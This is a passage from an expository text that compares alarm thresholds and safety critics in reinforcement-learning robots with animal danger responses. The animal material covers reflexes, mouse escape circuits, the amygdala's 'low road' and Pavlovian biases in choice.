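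Changing the threshold only trades false alarms for missed dangers, or the reverse, but telling danger from safety more accurately can reduce both. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* models jellyfish that flee from ambiguous touches, and treats the threshold (bias) and the accuracy (discrimination) as separate traits. The robot could improve its discrimination by adding a second detector as good as the first and stopping only when both raise an alarm. If their errors were independent, the pair would catch 90 per cent of dangers and flag 0.25 per cent of safe crossings. At a danger rate of 1 in 1,000, 27 per cent of alarms would be correct, and the total loss would drop from 55,900 points to about 13,000. Detectors that share a camera or an encoder would gain much less.

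### Critics that overestimate risk on purpose

The alarm rule needs a reasonable estimate of p, but a policy in training tends to find the actions whose risk the monitor underestimates. One remedy is to bias the estimates upwards. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a safety critic Q by minimising

½ E_data[(Q(s, a) − target)²] + α ( E_data[Q(s, a)] − E_π[Q(s, a)] )

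The first part is ordinary learning, which moves each estimate towards the value implied by the next state. The second part, weighted by α, lowers the estimates for actions in the stored data and raises them for actions that the current policy π would choose in the same states.

Suppose the delivery robot took the short route on 20 per cent of its recorded trips, and its current policy would take it 60 per cent of the time. If the critic stores each estimate separately, the formula adds α × (0.6 ÷ 0.2 − 1) to the short route's risk. With α at 0.05, the estimate rises by 0.1. The long route's estimate falls by 0.025, because the policy now takes that route less often than the records show. Weighted by how often the policy takes each route, the average risk estimate rises by 0.05. The method therefore overestimates the policy's overall risk, though it can underestimate the risk of a particular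 action. The bias disappears once the policy takes each route as often as the recorded trips did.

The agent proposes up to 100 actions and takes one only if its estimated risk is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

Here χ is the highest acceptable chance of failure per run. With γ at 0.99 and χ at 3 per cent, a recent failure rate of 1 per cent gives an ε of 0.0002. If the failure rate is above 3 per cent, ε is negative and no action passes, so the agent takes the least risky of the actions it proposed. Training also limits how much each update can change the policy, and penalizes risk using an adjustable Lagrange multiplier.

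Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the chance of failure after each update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

In this bound, ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, and δ is the limit on how far the policy can move. ε_C is the largest average change in risk that the new policy could cause in any state. As intended, the bound decreases as Δ increases.

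With the experiments' settings, however, the bound guarantees very little. The only value of ε_C the researchers could guarantee in advance was 2. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the last term is then about 2,800, while a probability can't exceed 1. Canceling that term would take an average overestimate of 28, but the program caps risk estimates at 1. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also note that extreme overestimation would halt the agent, since no action would pass. Capping proposals at 100 prevents this but breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is least accurate.

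The experiments are better evidence. In five simulated tasks, robots had to avoid traps, push a block without toppling it or pushing it out of bounds, or walk without falling. Over four runs per method, the method had up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. A stricter limit reduced failures but slowed learning. Failures still occurred with a limit of zero, because the agent learned about failure only by failing. It is unclear how much the overestimation contributed, since values of α from 0.05 to 5 gave nearly the same performance.

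One of the rival methods trained 20 critics and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Suppose five critics estimate the risk of a new corridor at 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.22. The average is 0.06, but the wide spread shows that the critics had too little data for their estimates to converge. A cautious program can act on the higher estimates, as Ju and colleagues' program did. Failures fell close to zero with the 20 critics too, but much later in training than with the conservative critic. Measuring disagreement can miss a danger, because critics trained on the same data may all make the same error.

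Designers should account for a critic's bias when setting the threshold. If the critic's risk estimates are five times the true risk, a robot with a 1 per cent threshold stops at a true risk of 0.2 per cent. At that risk, each stop loses 10 points and prevents an average loss of only 2.

### A limit on average fear

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, combined predicted harm and uncertainty in one fear signal:

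F = β × predicted chance of a safety violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty

A group of learned models predicts both parts a few steps ahead. The driving policy maximises reward subject to a limit, F₀, on average fear, enforced by an adjustable multiplier. A second mechanism hands control to an expert when fear exceeds a threshold. If recent events were hard to predict, the program lowers that threshold so the expert takes over sooner. The policy then learns from what the expert did.

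The researchers tested the policies in 100 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic, with the other vehicles altered to behave more dangerously. The new method collided in 13 per cent of them, an earlier fear-based method in 29 per cent and a standard learner in 44 per cent. Its average speed was only slightly lower. On a small wheeled robot, the new method completed all 20 trials in each of four obstacle layouts. In each of the two layouts with moving obstacles, the best rival completed 16 or 17.

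These results don't show whether the fear limit helped. Hu and colleagues report collisions, success and speed, but not the value of the limit or whether average fear stayed below it. They also didn't test the method without the limit. The expert's help may explain much of the improvement. For instance, when they moved the simulated car to a new route, the expert had already trained on it, while the other methods had to learn it without help.

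A limit on average fear also permits brief extremes. A car whose fear is 0.05 for 95 steps and 1 for the other five has an average just under 0.1. Average fear can also fall because the models have become more confident, even if the driving is no safer. The uncertainty term averages the spread that each model predicts and ignores differences between the models' predictions, so five models that confidently predict five different outcomes would produce a low value. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the signal may be badly calibrated in highly unusual scenarios or when sensors fail.

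### Alarms that prevent their own correction

A robot that misses a danger finds out when it falls, but one that stops at a false alarm gets no evidence that the alarm was false. An agent can therefore correct overconfidence more easily than excessive caution.

In *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, Meacham and Bergstrom (2016) argue that the smoke detector principle can't fully explain anxiety disorders, because it doesn't explain why only some individuals become too cautious. Their explanation uses the example of a fox that finds burrows. Digging up a rabbit earns 1 point and digging up a badger loses 1. In a good environment a quarter of burrows hold badgers, and in a bad one three quarters do. The fox doesn't know which environment it is in and starts by treating the two as equally likely.

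Each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. After one badger, the fox puts the chance of a bad environment at 75 per cent, but it should dig again because what it learns could be useful later. Once it has found two more badgers than rabbits, the chance is 90 per cent, and the best strategy is to stop digging permanently. A fox in a good environment has a (¼ ÷ ¾)², or 11 per cent, chance of reaching this point through bad luck.

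This matches the model's results. After 20 burrows, 11.1 per cent of foxes in good environments wrongly believed that they were in bad ones, while only 0.2 per cent made the opposite mistake. Overconfident foxes kept digging and discovered their error. The pessimists were following the best strategy for a single fox, so making foxes more optimistic would lower their average reward. Meacham and Bergstrom found a similar pattern when the fox could first listen for noises in the burrow.

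The delivery robot can get stuck in the same way. At a learning rate of 0.1, one fall raises its monitor's estimate of the risk on the stairs to 10 per cent. A fall loses the robot 1,000 points, so the short route beats the long one only if the risk is below about 0.2 per cent, and the robot switches to the long route. The building manager then installs a barrier that makes the landing completely safe. It would take 38 safe crossings to bring the estimate below 0.2 per cent, but the robot no longer crosses the landing. It loses 2 points on every trip from then on, and its records contain no evidence of the mistake.

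A second problem arises if an alarm becomes more sensitive each time it goes off, because each alarm then makes further alarms more likely. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, describe this risk in the body and suspect that failures to contain it contribute to chronic pain. If the robot's threshold drops by a tenth after every alarm, it falls from 1 per cent to below 0.5 per cent after seven alarms. Lowering the threshold only after a confirmed fall or near miss would avoid this cycle.

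### Testing an alarm safely

Sending the robot back to the stairs is risky if nobody knows whether the barrier works. If it works, the robot gains 2 points per trip over the long route. If it doesn't, each crossing still has a 2 per cent risk of a fall and scores an average of 18.2 points less than the long route. The robot would then lose about 910 points on average by the time another fall sent it back to the long route. Trying the stairs raises the expected score if the chance that the barrier works is above about 31 per cent with 1,000 trips left, or about 80 per cent with only 100 left.

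A short test is also weak evidence of safety. Even with a useless barrier, the robot has a 46 per cent chance of making 38 safe crossings in a row, so a lucky run could lead the monitor to treat the stairs as safe. The robot would need about 1,500 crossings without a fall to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 0.2 per cent. For serious harms, designers need evidence that doesn't depend on waiting for accidents.

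Near misses can provide this evidence, because each crossing shows how close the robot came to the edge, even if it didn't fall. If the robot never comes within half a metre of the edge, designers get useful evidence much sooner than they would by counting falls. They can also make falls less harmful during the test. If a tether reduces the penalty for a fall from 1,000 points to 20, the alarm rule's threshold rises to 50 per cent, and the robot can ignore most alarms while it collects data. Several robots can also share their records, so that they all benefit from one test and one robot's bad luck doesn't keep it away from the stairs.

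A person or an expert controller can also drive the robot while the monitor records alarms without acting on them. This shows how often the monitor raises an alarm on safe crossings. However, the expert may cross more carefully than the robot would, so a safe crossing doesn't prove that the alarm was false for the robot's own policy. Hu and colleagues' hand-overs have the same limitation, although they let the car keep gathering experience in situations it would otherwise have to avoid.

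When an occasional fall is acceptable, the robot could ignore a random 1 per cent of its alarms and record what happens. If one crossing in 1,000 is dangerous, this would give about 51 tests and one fall per 100,000 crossings. The sample would be free of the usual bias, but it would be too small to tell reliably whether 1.9 per cent of alarms are right, which is enough to justify stopping, or only 0.5 per cent, which isn't.

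## Fast danger responses in animals

Animals face the same trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms, and several parts of the nervous system handle it at different speeds. The table lists them roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are only loosely comparable, because some are for the start of a movement and others are for the arrival of a signal.

| Layer | Input | Computation | Output | Time | What can override or adjust it |
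|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal withdrawal reflex | Damage signals from the skin | Matches the injured spot to the muscles that pull it away | The limb withdraws | About 0.1 s in the human leg | Signals from the brain |
| Pain fibres | Heat, pressure, irritant chemicals | Convert intensity into a firing rate | A signal to the spinal cord | About 0.07 s (fast) or 1 s (slow) over a metre | Inhibition in the spinal cord |
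| Parabrachial nucleus | Pain, sickness, suffocation | Pools many harms into one alarm | Less eating, freezing, learning | Not precisely known | Hunger |
| Midbrain escape circuit | Looming shapes, sudden sounds | Compares the threat with a threshold | A run for shelter | About 0.25 s in mice | Inhibition, experience, cortex |
| Amygdala | Sights and sounds with a history | Links a cue to past harm | Freezing, stress hormones, a faster heartbeat | Signal arrives in 0.012 s in rats | Prefrontal cortex, new learning |

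### Reflexes and pain fibres

When someone steps on a pin, damage-sensing nerve cells called nociceptors send a signal to the spinal cord. Cells there excite the muscles that bend the leg and inhibit those that straighten it, while others stiffen the opposite leg so that the person doesn't fall over. The reflex doesn't need the brain and can survive below a complete spinal injury. To time it, researchers shock a nerve at the ankle and record from a muscle at the back of the thigh, which typically responds 90 to 150 milliseconds later. Which muscles contract depends on which patch of skin is hurt, so the limb moves away from the source.

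Nociceptors send signals along two main kinds of fibre. A-delta fibres, which are thin and have an insulating sheath, conduct at roughly 5 to 30 metres per second, and C fibres, which have no sheath, conduct at 0.5 to 2. A signal travelling the metre or so from foot to spinal cord takes about 67 milliseconds at 15 metres per second and a second at 1 metre per second. A stubbed toe therefore hurts sharply at first and then with a dull burn. The foot has already moved by the time the second pain arrives, so triggering the withdrawal can't be the slow fibres' function. They are better suited to making the person protect the toe afterwards.

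The brain can strengthen or weaken these responses through pathways that run down to the spinal cord. A cook can often hold a hot dish long enough to put it down. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025), a review of computational models, describes one kind of natural pain relief as a flexible decision that balances avoiding pain against seeking reward. The nociceptors in the cook's fingers may be a harm monitor, since they respond to the heat whatever the dish is worth, but the withdrawal is not, because its strength can depend on what the cook would lose by letting go. The review also describes a hypothesis about chronic pain in which protecting an injury can hide the evidence that it has healed, similar to the case of the robot that never retested the stairs.

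### A general alarm in the brainstem

The parabrachial nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, receives many of the pain signals from the spinal cord. Some of its neurons contain a signalling molecule called CGRP, and these respond to painful heat, electric shocks, itch, sickness and high levels of carbon dioxide. Richard Palmiter described these neurons as a general alarm in a 2018 review.

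Because these neurons respond to so many kinds of harm, their activity alone doesn't show which one is occurring. In that respect they resemble the delivery robot's fire-alarm relay more than its bumper switch. They send signals to the amygdala and other areas, and can stop an animal eating or make it freeze. Artificially activating them in place of a shock can teach mice to fear a cue, and silencing the neurons weakens learning from real shocks.

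Much of the evidence comes from calcium imaging, whose fluorescent signal lags behind the cells' firing, so the alarm's exact latency is uncertain. Competing needs can weaken the alarm. Alhadeff and colleagues reported in 2018 that hunger reduced mice's responses to lasting, inflammatory pain, partly by acting on the parabrachial nucleus, but left their responses to brief painful stimuli intact. This makes sense if a starving animal can neglect a sore paw without much harm but still needs to pull it away from something hot.

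### How a mouse starts to run

Some escape circuits are very direct. In fish, each of two large neurons called Mauthner cells receives signals from the inner ear and activates muscles on the opposite side of the body, so the fish can start turning away within milliseconds of detecting a threat. Mice also have a short path, which runs from the retina to the superior colliculus, on the roof of the midbrain, and then to the nearby periaqueductal gray, which helps control defensive behavior. But *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* emphasizes that animals often detect a predator well before they flee, and sometimes don't flee at all, so something between detection and movement must determine when the animal runs.

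*A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions* (Evans, Stempel and colleagues, 2018) traced that step to a single connection. The researchers put mice in an arena with a shelter and showed them dark spots that expanded overhead like an attacking bird. When the spots contrasted more with the background, the mice escaped more often, reacted sooner and ran faster. A simple model that used the difference between the level of threat and a threshold fitted this behavior well.

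The researchers then recorded calcium signals from excitatory neurons in both regions as the mice moved around. Activity in the colliculus varied with the strength of the threat and predicted escape. In mice that had become wary after seeing high-contrast spots repeatedly, this activity predicted spontaneous flights better than chance from about two seconds before they began. Activity in the dorsal (upper) part of the grey instead reflected the choice to escape, and was higher during an escape than during an ordinary run at a similar speed.

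Recordings alone can't show that a region causes escape, so the researchers also switched parts of the circuit off.

| What they silenced | Effect on escape from the spots |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons in the dorsal grey, using light | Mice escaped in 3% of trials and froze in 86% |
| Excitatory neurons in the colliculus, using light | Mice escaped in 18% of trials, at 77% of normal vigour |
| Amygdala, using a drug | No significant change in how often mice escaped, but less vigour |
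| Primary visual cortex, using a drug | No significant change in how often mice escaped, but less vigour |
| The connection from colliculus to grey, using a drug | Mice stopped escaping |

Mice with a silenced periaqueductal grey still reacted in 269 milliseconds, but they froze instead of escaping. They had therefore detected the threat and lost only the escape response. The amygdala and visual cortex results come from four mice each, so they don't rule out a modest effect on how often mice escape.

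Evans and colleagues studied the connection in brain slices to see how it sets a threshold. Inputs from the colliculus produced only small responses in the grey, and often none. An input's effect on a neuron in the grey also fades quickly, with a time constant of about 28 milliseconds. In a simple model of such a cell, 70 per cent of the effect remains after 10 milliseconds and 3 per cent after 100. Inputs arriving every 10 milliseconds therefore build up to more than three times the effect of one input, while inputs every 100 milliseconds barely add up. Brief activity in the colliculus would usually fade without making neurons in the grey fire, but a sustained burst could trigger them.

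Two features of the circuit help signals of strong threats get through. The synapses strengthen briefly when signals arrive in quick succession, and neurons in the colliculus excite each other, which prolongs the burst of firing. To test whether the connection was necessary, the researchers engineered the colliculus neurons so that a drug would weaken their synapses without stopping them from firing. In brain slices, the drug cut transmission to the grey by 71 per cent. When the researchers infused it at this connection in living mice, the mice no longer escaped from the spots, and doubling the strength or rate of artificial stimulation in the colliculus did not restore escape.

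This is strong causal evidence, though some of the tests used only three to five mice. The circuit resembles a robot's hand-over, with the colliculus supplying the danger estimate and its connection to the grey supplying the limit. But the main experiment varied the threat and not the reward for staying, so it doesn't show whether colliculus activity would stay the same if the mouse had more to gain. The two regions' roles may also overlap more than the experiment suggests, since other recordings show that cells in the dorsal grey also track the distance to a threat and behaviors such as freezing.

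### An adjustable threshold

The mouse's threshold for escape can change. *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024) identifies inhibitory neurons in the periaqueductal gray that fire continuously and hold back the neurons that start an escape. Making these inhibitory neurons more or less active when a threat appeared changed how likely the mouse was to run. The brain can therefore make the animal more cautious without changing its estimate of the danger, much as a designer can lower a robot's limit without retraining its critic.

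Other brain areas also connect to the circuit. *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* describes inhibitory fibres that run to the colliculus from part of the thalamus, the brain's main relay for the senses. Mice shown three dark spots within three seconds ran back to a shelter 40 centimetres away about 98 per cent of the time, and activity in these fibres was low just before they ran. *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* reports that mice can learn to suppress escape, and suggests that the cortex, thalamus or basal ganglia might produce this effect by reducing activity in the colliculus.

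Bad experiences can instead make animals more cautious. In *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity*, mice that had received a shock they couldn't escape stayed farther from a threat, even weeks later. The researchers recorded 1,395 units in the superior colliculus of 31 mice. Of those that responded when a mouse suddenly accelerated, 87 per cent became active before the movement began.

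The cortex can also start an escape, so the midbrain circuit is not the only route. In *Direct auditory cortical input to the lateral periaqueductal gray*, researchers made mice run by activating a path from the auditory cortex to the periaqueductal grey that bypasses the colliculus. Activating the path through the colliculus made them run faster and reach top speed sooner. In *An intralayer microcircuit in the temporal association cortex underlies sensory-induced escape*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that the temporal association cortex is also part of the escape system.

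Researchers are still studying how much input the periaqueductal grey needs. A 2025 conference poster listed by World Wide reports that its neurons are highly excitable and need only a few inputs to fire. This fits with the weak connection if each input often fails to get through, but it also means that fewer mistaken inputs could make the neurons fire. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, conjectures that a threshold set too low might contribute to post-traumatic stress and generalised anxiety.

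### The amygdala and the two roads

The amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, is especially important for responding to threats learned from experience. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone just before it receives a shock to the foot. Signals about the tone and the shock meet in the amygdala, where the pairing strengthens the connections that carry the tone signal. After a few pairings, the tone alone makes the rat freeze, raises its blood pressure and triggers the release of stress hormones. If the tone is then repeated without the shock, the response fades, partly because the prefrontal cortex learns to suppress it. The original memory often survives, so the fear can return.

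In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux found that rats could learn to fear a simple tone without their auditory cortex, but not without the auditory thalamus, which sends sound signals to the cortex. He proposed that danger signals reach the amygdala by two routes. The "low road" runs straight from the thalamus and carries a crude signal, while the "high road" goes through the cortex and carries a detailed one. In rats, a sound takes about 12 milliseconds to reach the amygdala by the low road and nearly twice as long by the high road. The difference of about 10 milliseconds is small compared with the 250 milliseconds or so that a mouse takes to react to a looming spot.

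The main dispute is about vision in humans and other primates. The amygdala receives no direct input from the eye. *I'll take the low road* describes LeDoux's suggestion that signals about visual threats reach the amygdala from the superior colliculus through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus.

Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs challenged this account in 2010. They argued that the visual cortex is fast enough to make a shortcut unnecessary, that there was little anatomical evidence in primates for a continuous route through the pulvinar, and that amygdala responses were often slower than the theory predicted. They also cited a patient who still detected fearful faces rapidly after both amygdalas were destroyed. They proposed many routes instead of two, with signals passing through several cortical areas in parallel and the pulvinar helping to coordinate them. In *A multi-pathway hypothesis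 for human visual fear signaling* (2015), Silverstein and Ingvar proposed one route below the cortex and four through it.

The best timing evidence for a human low road comes from a 2016 study by Constantino Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues, who recorded directly from the amygdala in epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The amygdala responded differently to fearful faces from 74 milliseconds after they appeared, well before the visual cortex showed a similar difference. Blurred faces, which keep only coarse detail, produced the early response, but faces with only fine detail did not. Unpleasant scenes did not produce it either, which suggests that the response signals particular expressions more than danger in general.

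The recordings show when a signal arrived but not the route it took. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* notes that neurons in the higher visual cortex of monkeys can distinguish faces and objects within 70 to 100 milliseconds, so 74 milliseconds doesn't rule out a route through the cortex. The route is also uncertain in *Fast Detection of Snakes and Emotional Faces in the Macaque Amygdala*, which found that the activity of 95 amygdala neurons separated snakes and emotional faces from other images within 100 milliseconds. These neurons responded less to other predators than to snakes, so their activity was not simply a measure of how dangerous an animal was.

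Evidence for the physical route has improved since 2010. *Connectivity between the superior colliculus and the amygdala* (Rafal, Koller and colleagues, 2015) used brain scans to trace a path through the pulvinar in living humans and macaques. Such scans infer the direction of fibres from the movement of water and can't show where one neuron connects to the next. *Colocalization of Tectal Inputs With Amygdala-Projecting Neurons in the Macaque Pulvinar* (Elorette, Forcelli and colleagues, 2018) injected tracers at both ends of the route and looked for places in the pulvinar where its two halves could meet.

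In *Rapid processing of threatening faces in the amygdala of nonhuman primates*, researchers injected the amygdala of monkeys with a rabies virus, which spreads backwards from neuron to neuron. It labelled many cells in the pulvinar but few in the colliculus. The link from the colliculus may be weak, or the researchers may have stopped the virus too early to see all of it. *An afferent white matter pathway from the pulvinar to the amygdala* links the second half of the route to how well people recognise fear, but notes that the cortex strongly influences the pulvinar, so even a route that exists anatomically can carry information the cortex has shaped.

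The idea that the low road depends on coarse vision has weaker support. *Investigating the hemiretinal asymmetry in emotion processing* measured electrical activity at the scalp and found that people processed fearful faces rapidly at every level of detail. Coarse detail sped up the early response only to neutral faces. Weidner, Götze and colleagues (2026) also say in *Distinct Visual Pathways of Threat Retrieval in Fear‐Conditioned Faces* that it is unknown whether any coarse, fast signal extends to neutral faces that people have learned to fear. A general harm monitor would need to respond to learned threats like these.

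*An auditory “low road” for threat processing in humans* (Cinca-Tomás, Kosteletou-Kassotaki and colleagues, 2026) tested learned threats directly. People heard male and female voices whose loudness fluctuated either 40 or 10 times a second. Fast fluctuations give screams their rough sound. One voice came to predict an unpleasant burst of noise, while the other stayed harmless.

In 28 people, the voices with fast fluctuations produced a larger brain response 48 to 78 milliseconds after the voices began, but only once the noise had made the situation threatening. Among 31 other people, those with a denser fibre tract between the auditory thalamus and the right amygdala had a stronger amygdala response to the rough, threatening voice. The researchers found no such link on the left side, or for the tract to the auditory cortex.

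These findings fit a human auditory low road but don't establish one. The early response was just as large for the harmless voice, so it looks more like general alertness than detection of a particular threat. The pupils also narrowed in a period that began at the start of the sound, before they could have reacted to it. People were slower, though more accurate, at locating the threatening voice. The timing and anatomical data also come from different people, and Cinca-Tomás and colleagues stress that their results are correlational. The evidence for a low road is much stronger for hearing in rodents, where researchers have cut the competing routes, than for any sense in humans.

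### Planning, freezing and flight

An animal's defence passes through several stages as a threat gets closer, as Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester argued in 1988. The two-roads picture suggests only two systems, a quick one that reacts and a slow one that thinks.

| Threat | Typical defence | Areas most involved |
|---|---|---|
| Possible but not yet detected | Safer feeding times and routes | Cortex and hippocampus |
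| Detected at a distance | Freezing and watching | Forebrain areas including the amygdala, and the lower part of the periaqueductal grey |
| About to strike | Flight, or fighting if trapped | Midbrain, including the dorsal grey |

Mice show part of this sequence in the laboratory. They tend to freeze when a dark spot glides across a screen above them and to flee when the spot expands. *Off Starburst Amacrine Cells in the Retina Trigger Looming-Evoked Fear Responses* links the gliding spot to a nearby predator and the expanding spot to an attacking one. In 2007, Dean Mobbs and colleagues found a similar progression in people. Volunteers in a brain scanner steered a figure through a maze while a virtual predator that could give them real electric shocks chased it. As the predator closed in, brain activity shifted from the prefrontal cortex towards the periaqueductal grey.

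An animal's distances from a predator and from shelter affect which responses can work. Suppose a mouse is 40 centimetres from its shelter and runs at 80 centimetres per second. Allowing 0.27 seconds to react, it needs 0.77 seconds to get home, and a hawk diving at 10 metres per second covers 7.7 metres in that time. If the hawk is closer than that, the mouse can't reach the shelter first. Freezing might still save it, but only if the hawk hasn't seen it. An alarm that measured only the hawk's distance would leave out the distance to the shelter, which also affects whether the mouse can escape.

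A division into one fast and one slow system fits these facts poorly. Freezing requires the animal to hold still, so it is not a weaker form of running, and silencing part of the periaqueductal grey replaced one with the other. The stages share this structure, since different regions of it contribute to freezing and to flight. Slow processes such as learning can also prepare fast ones. After Evans and colleagues repeatedly showed mice high-contrast spots, the mice cut their time in the danger zone from 35 to 5 per cent and fled spontaneously more often when they entered it.

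This is a reason to give a robot several graded responses to danger instead of a single switch between its normal policy and an emergency stop. The robot might plan a longer route when a crowd is likely, slow down when it sees one, and brake only when a collision is close. These responses could use the same estimate of danger or different ones.

### Defence and the feeling of fear

LeDoux later objected to how he and others had used the word "fear". He now distinguishes the circuits that detect threats and control defensive responses from the conscious feeling of being afraid. In his view, the amygdala and midbrain are part of these circuits, while the feeling depends on cortical networks that let a person represent what is happening to them. A mouse that freezes has an active defensive circuit, but the freezing alone doesn't show what the mouse feels, if anything.

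Several findings show that defensive responses and feelings can occur separately. Some people blinded by damage to the visual cortex still have amygdala responses to fearful faces that they don't consciously see. Conversely, Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported in 2013 that three women with damage to both amygdalas panicked after breathing air high in carbon dioxide. The amygdala is therefore not necessary for every kind of fear, although other subcortical areas may have produced the panic.

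Other neuroscientists reject such a sharp separation. Jaak Panksepp argued that ancient circuits below the cortex, including the periaqueductal grey, generate basic feelings in all mammals. Electrically stimulating this region can cause symptoms of panic in people, which supports his view, but LeDoux can reply that the stimulation produces a feeling only once its effects reach the cortex. The experiment can't easily distinguish between these explanations, because the people who report the panic have a working cortex.

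LeDoux and Panksepp disagree about which brain processes produce feelings, and showing that a robot functions like an animal doesn't settle the question. A robot could have a danger estimate, an adjustable threshold and a rapid escape response, as the mouse does. On LeDoux's account, it would still lack the processes that make a person feel afraid. On Panksepp's, it would lack the ancient brain circuits that he thought produce feelings.

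## How animals weigh danger against overall value

After a mouse has escaped to its shelter, it must decide when to go out and feed again, a choice that depends on food as well as danger. Psychologists describe two kinds of control over such choices. Under instrumental control, an animal picks actions by their learned consequences, much as a robot uses Q-values. Under Pavlovian control, a predicted outcome triggers a built-in reaction, such as approaching food or withdrawing from pain, whether or not that reaction helps in the current situation. The two usually lead to the same action, so researchers learn most from experiments in which they conflict.

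### Built-in responses that backfire

In 1969, David and Harriet Williams lit a key for a few seconds before giving pigeons food, but withheld the food whenever a pigeon pecked the key. The pigeons kept pecking and lost much of their food. In a similar experiment, Wayne Hershberger (1986) found that chicks kept chasing a food cup that retreated twice as fast as they approached and came closer when they walked away.

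Peter Dayan, Yael Niv, Ben Seymour and Nathaniel Daw explained this kind of behavior in 2006 with a weight, ω, between 0 and 1. The pigeon's tendency towards each action is

peck: (1 − ω) × advantage of pecking + ω × V

hold back: (1 − ω) × advantage of holding back

An action's advantage is how much better it is than the pigeon's average behavior, and V is the food the pigeon expects when the key lights up. If holding back earns 1 unit of food and pecking earns none, the tendency to hold back exceeds the tendency to peck by (1 − ω) − ωV. The table shows the behavior a pigeon would settle into if it chose at random but favored the stronger tendency (a softmax rule with a factor of 5).

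| Weight on the built-in response, ω | Trials with a peck | Food expected, V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 43% | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.30 |

The pigeon in this model has correctly learned that pecking loses the food, but the prospect of food still drives it to peck. The more it pecks, the less food it comes to expect, which weakens the urge. Pecking therefore continues at a moderate rate.

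The prospect of reward seems to encourage action and the prospect of punishment to discourage it, whatever the task requires. Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2012) showed people four pictures. Two required pressing a button, one to win money and the other to avoid losing it. The other two required doing nothing, again one to win and the other to avoid a loss. People learned to press more easily than to hold still when they could win money, but learned to hold still more easily when they could lose it. The effect can be more severe in rats. When Laughlin and colleagues (2020) trained rats to move to avoid a signalled shock, about a quarter failed because they froze.

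The bias also affects planning. Quentin Huys and colleagues (2012) asked people to plan a sequence of moves that gained or lost money. Participants tended to stop considering a sequence once it included a large loss, even when later gains would have outweighed it.

The bias seems to weaken when learning is worthwhile. Hayley Dorfman and Samuel Gershman (2019) found that it influenced people more when their actions made no difference to the outcome.

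### Opponent signals in the brain

Pavlovian fear needs a prediction of harm, but the brain could derive that prediction from a general estimate of value. The evidence for a separate system that predicts harm is mixed.

Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when an outcome is better than expected and pause when it is worse. They fire slowly at rest, so a drop in their firing rate can convey little about how much worse the outcome was. Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, proposed that serotonin signals outcomes that are worse than expected. The prediction error would then be the dopamine signal minus the serotonin signal.

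| | Fast changes | Slow changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Outcomes better than expected | Average rate of punishment |
| Serotonin | Outcomes worse than expected | Average rate of reward |

The slow serotonin signal comes from a form of learning that compares each reward with the average. Suppose an animal that has had no food starts to receive 1 unit a minute without warning, and its running average moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward. The first unit raises the average to 0.1, leaving an error of 0.9. By the tenth, the average has reached 0.65 and the error has dropped to 0.35. If the food then stops, the next error is about −0.6 and fades over the following minutes. This matches an older observation by the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit that people enjoy a run of rewards less as it goes on and feel upset when it ends.

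Some evidence supports the proposal. Depleting serotonin affects behavior much as amphetamine does, and drugs that boost serotonin suppress feeding and other behaviors that dopamine promotes. But some experiments found that extra serotonin in the nucleus accumbens, a reward area, raises dopamine there, and serotonin neurons respond only weakly to painful stimuli. Daw and colleagues presented the fast serotonin signal as speculation, and in 2007 Daw and other researchers assigned the average rate of reward to slow changes in dopamine instead.

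The proposal divides one overall evaluator between two chemicals, so even if it is right, serotonin would not be a harm monitor. Its slow signal would rise when food became plentiful, and its fast signal would respond to a missing meal as well as to a shock.

Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, describe a different division. In their model, a single dopamine error trains two pathways in the striatum. The "go" pathway, G, grows stronger after good surprises and comes to represent an action's benefits. The "no-go" pathway, N, grows stronger after bad ones and represents its costs. The animal compares actions by

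(1 + ρ) G − (1 − ρ) N

where ρ reflects the level of dopamine at the moment of choice. Suppose a risky route has G = 2 and N = 1.5, and a safe route has G = 1.2 and N = 0.5. With ρ at 0, the safe route wins by 0.7 to 0.5. With ρ at 0.5, the risky route wins by 2.25 to 1.55, although the animal has learned nothing new. This fits experiments in which people and rats took more risks as dopamine in the striatum rose.

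The model raises ρ where rewards have been plentiful and lowers it where they have been scarce. In simulations, this adjustment helped most when rewards were scarce and there were many actions to choose from. Even the best action usually fails there, so an ordinary learner keeps abandoning it, while a learner that focuses on drawbacks can rule out the worst actions. However, the no-go pathway, like the negative half of OVaRLAP, learns from any outcome that is worse than expected, so it is not specific to harm.

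### Learning from pain and from its absence

Jepma, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain*, looked for separate systems within pain learning. In a brain scanner, 83 people each made 144 choices between two options. Either option could lead to painful heat on the leg, and the chance of pain from each drifted over time. People took a placebo, levodopa (which the body turns into dopamine) or naltrexone (which blocks the body's own opioids).

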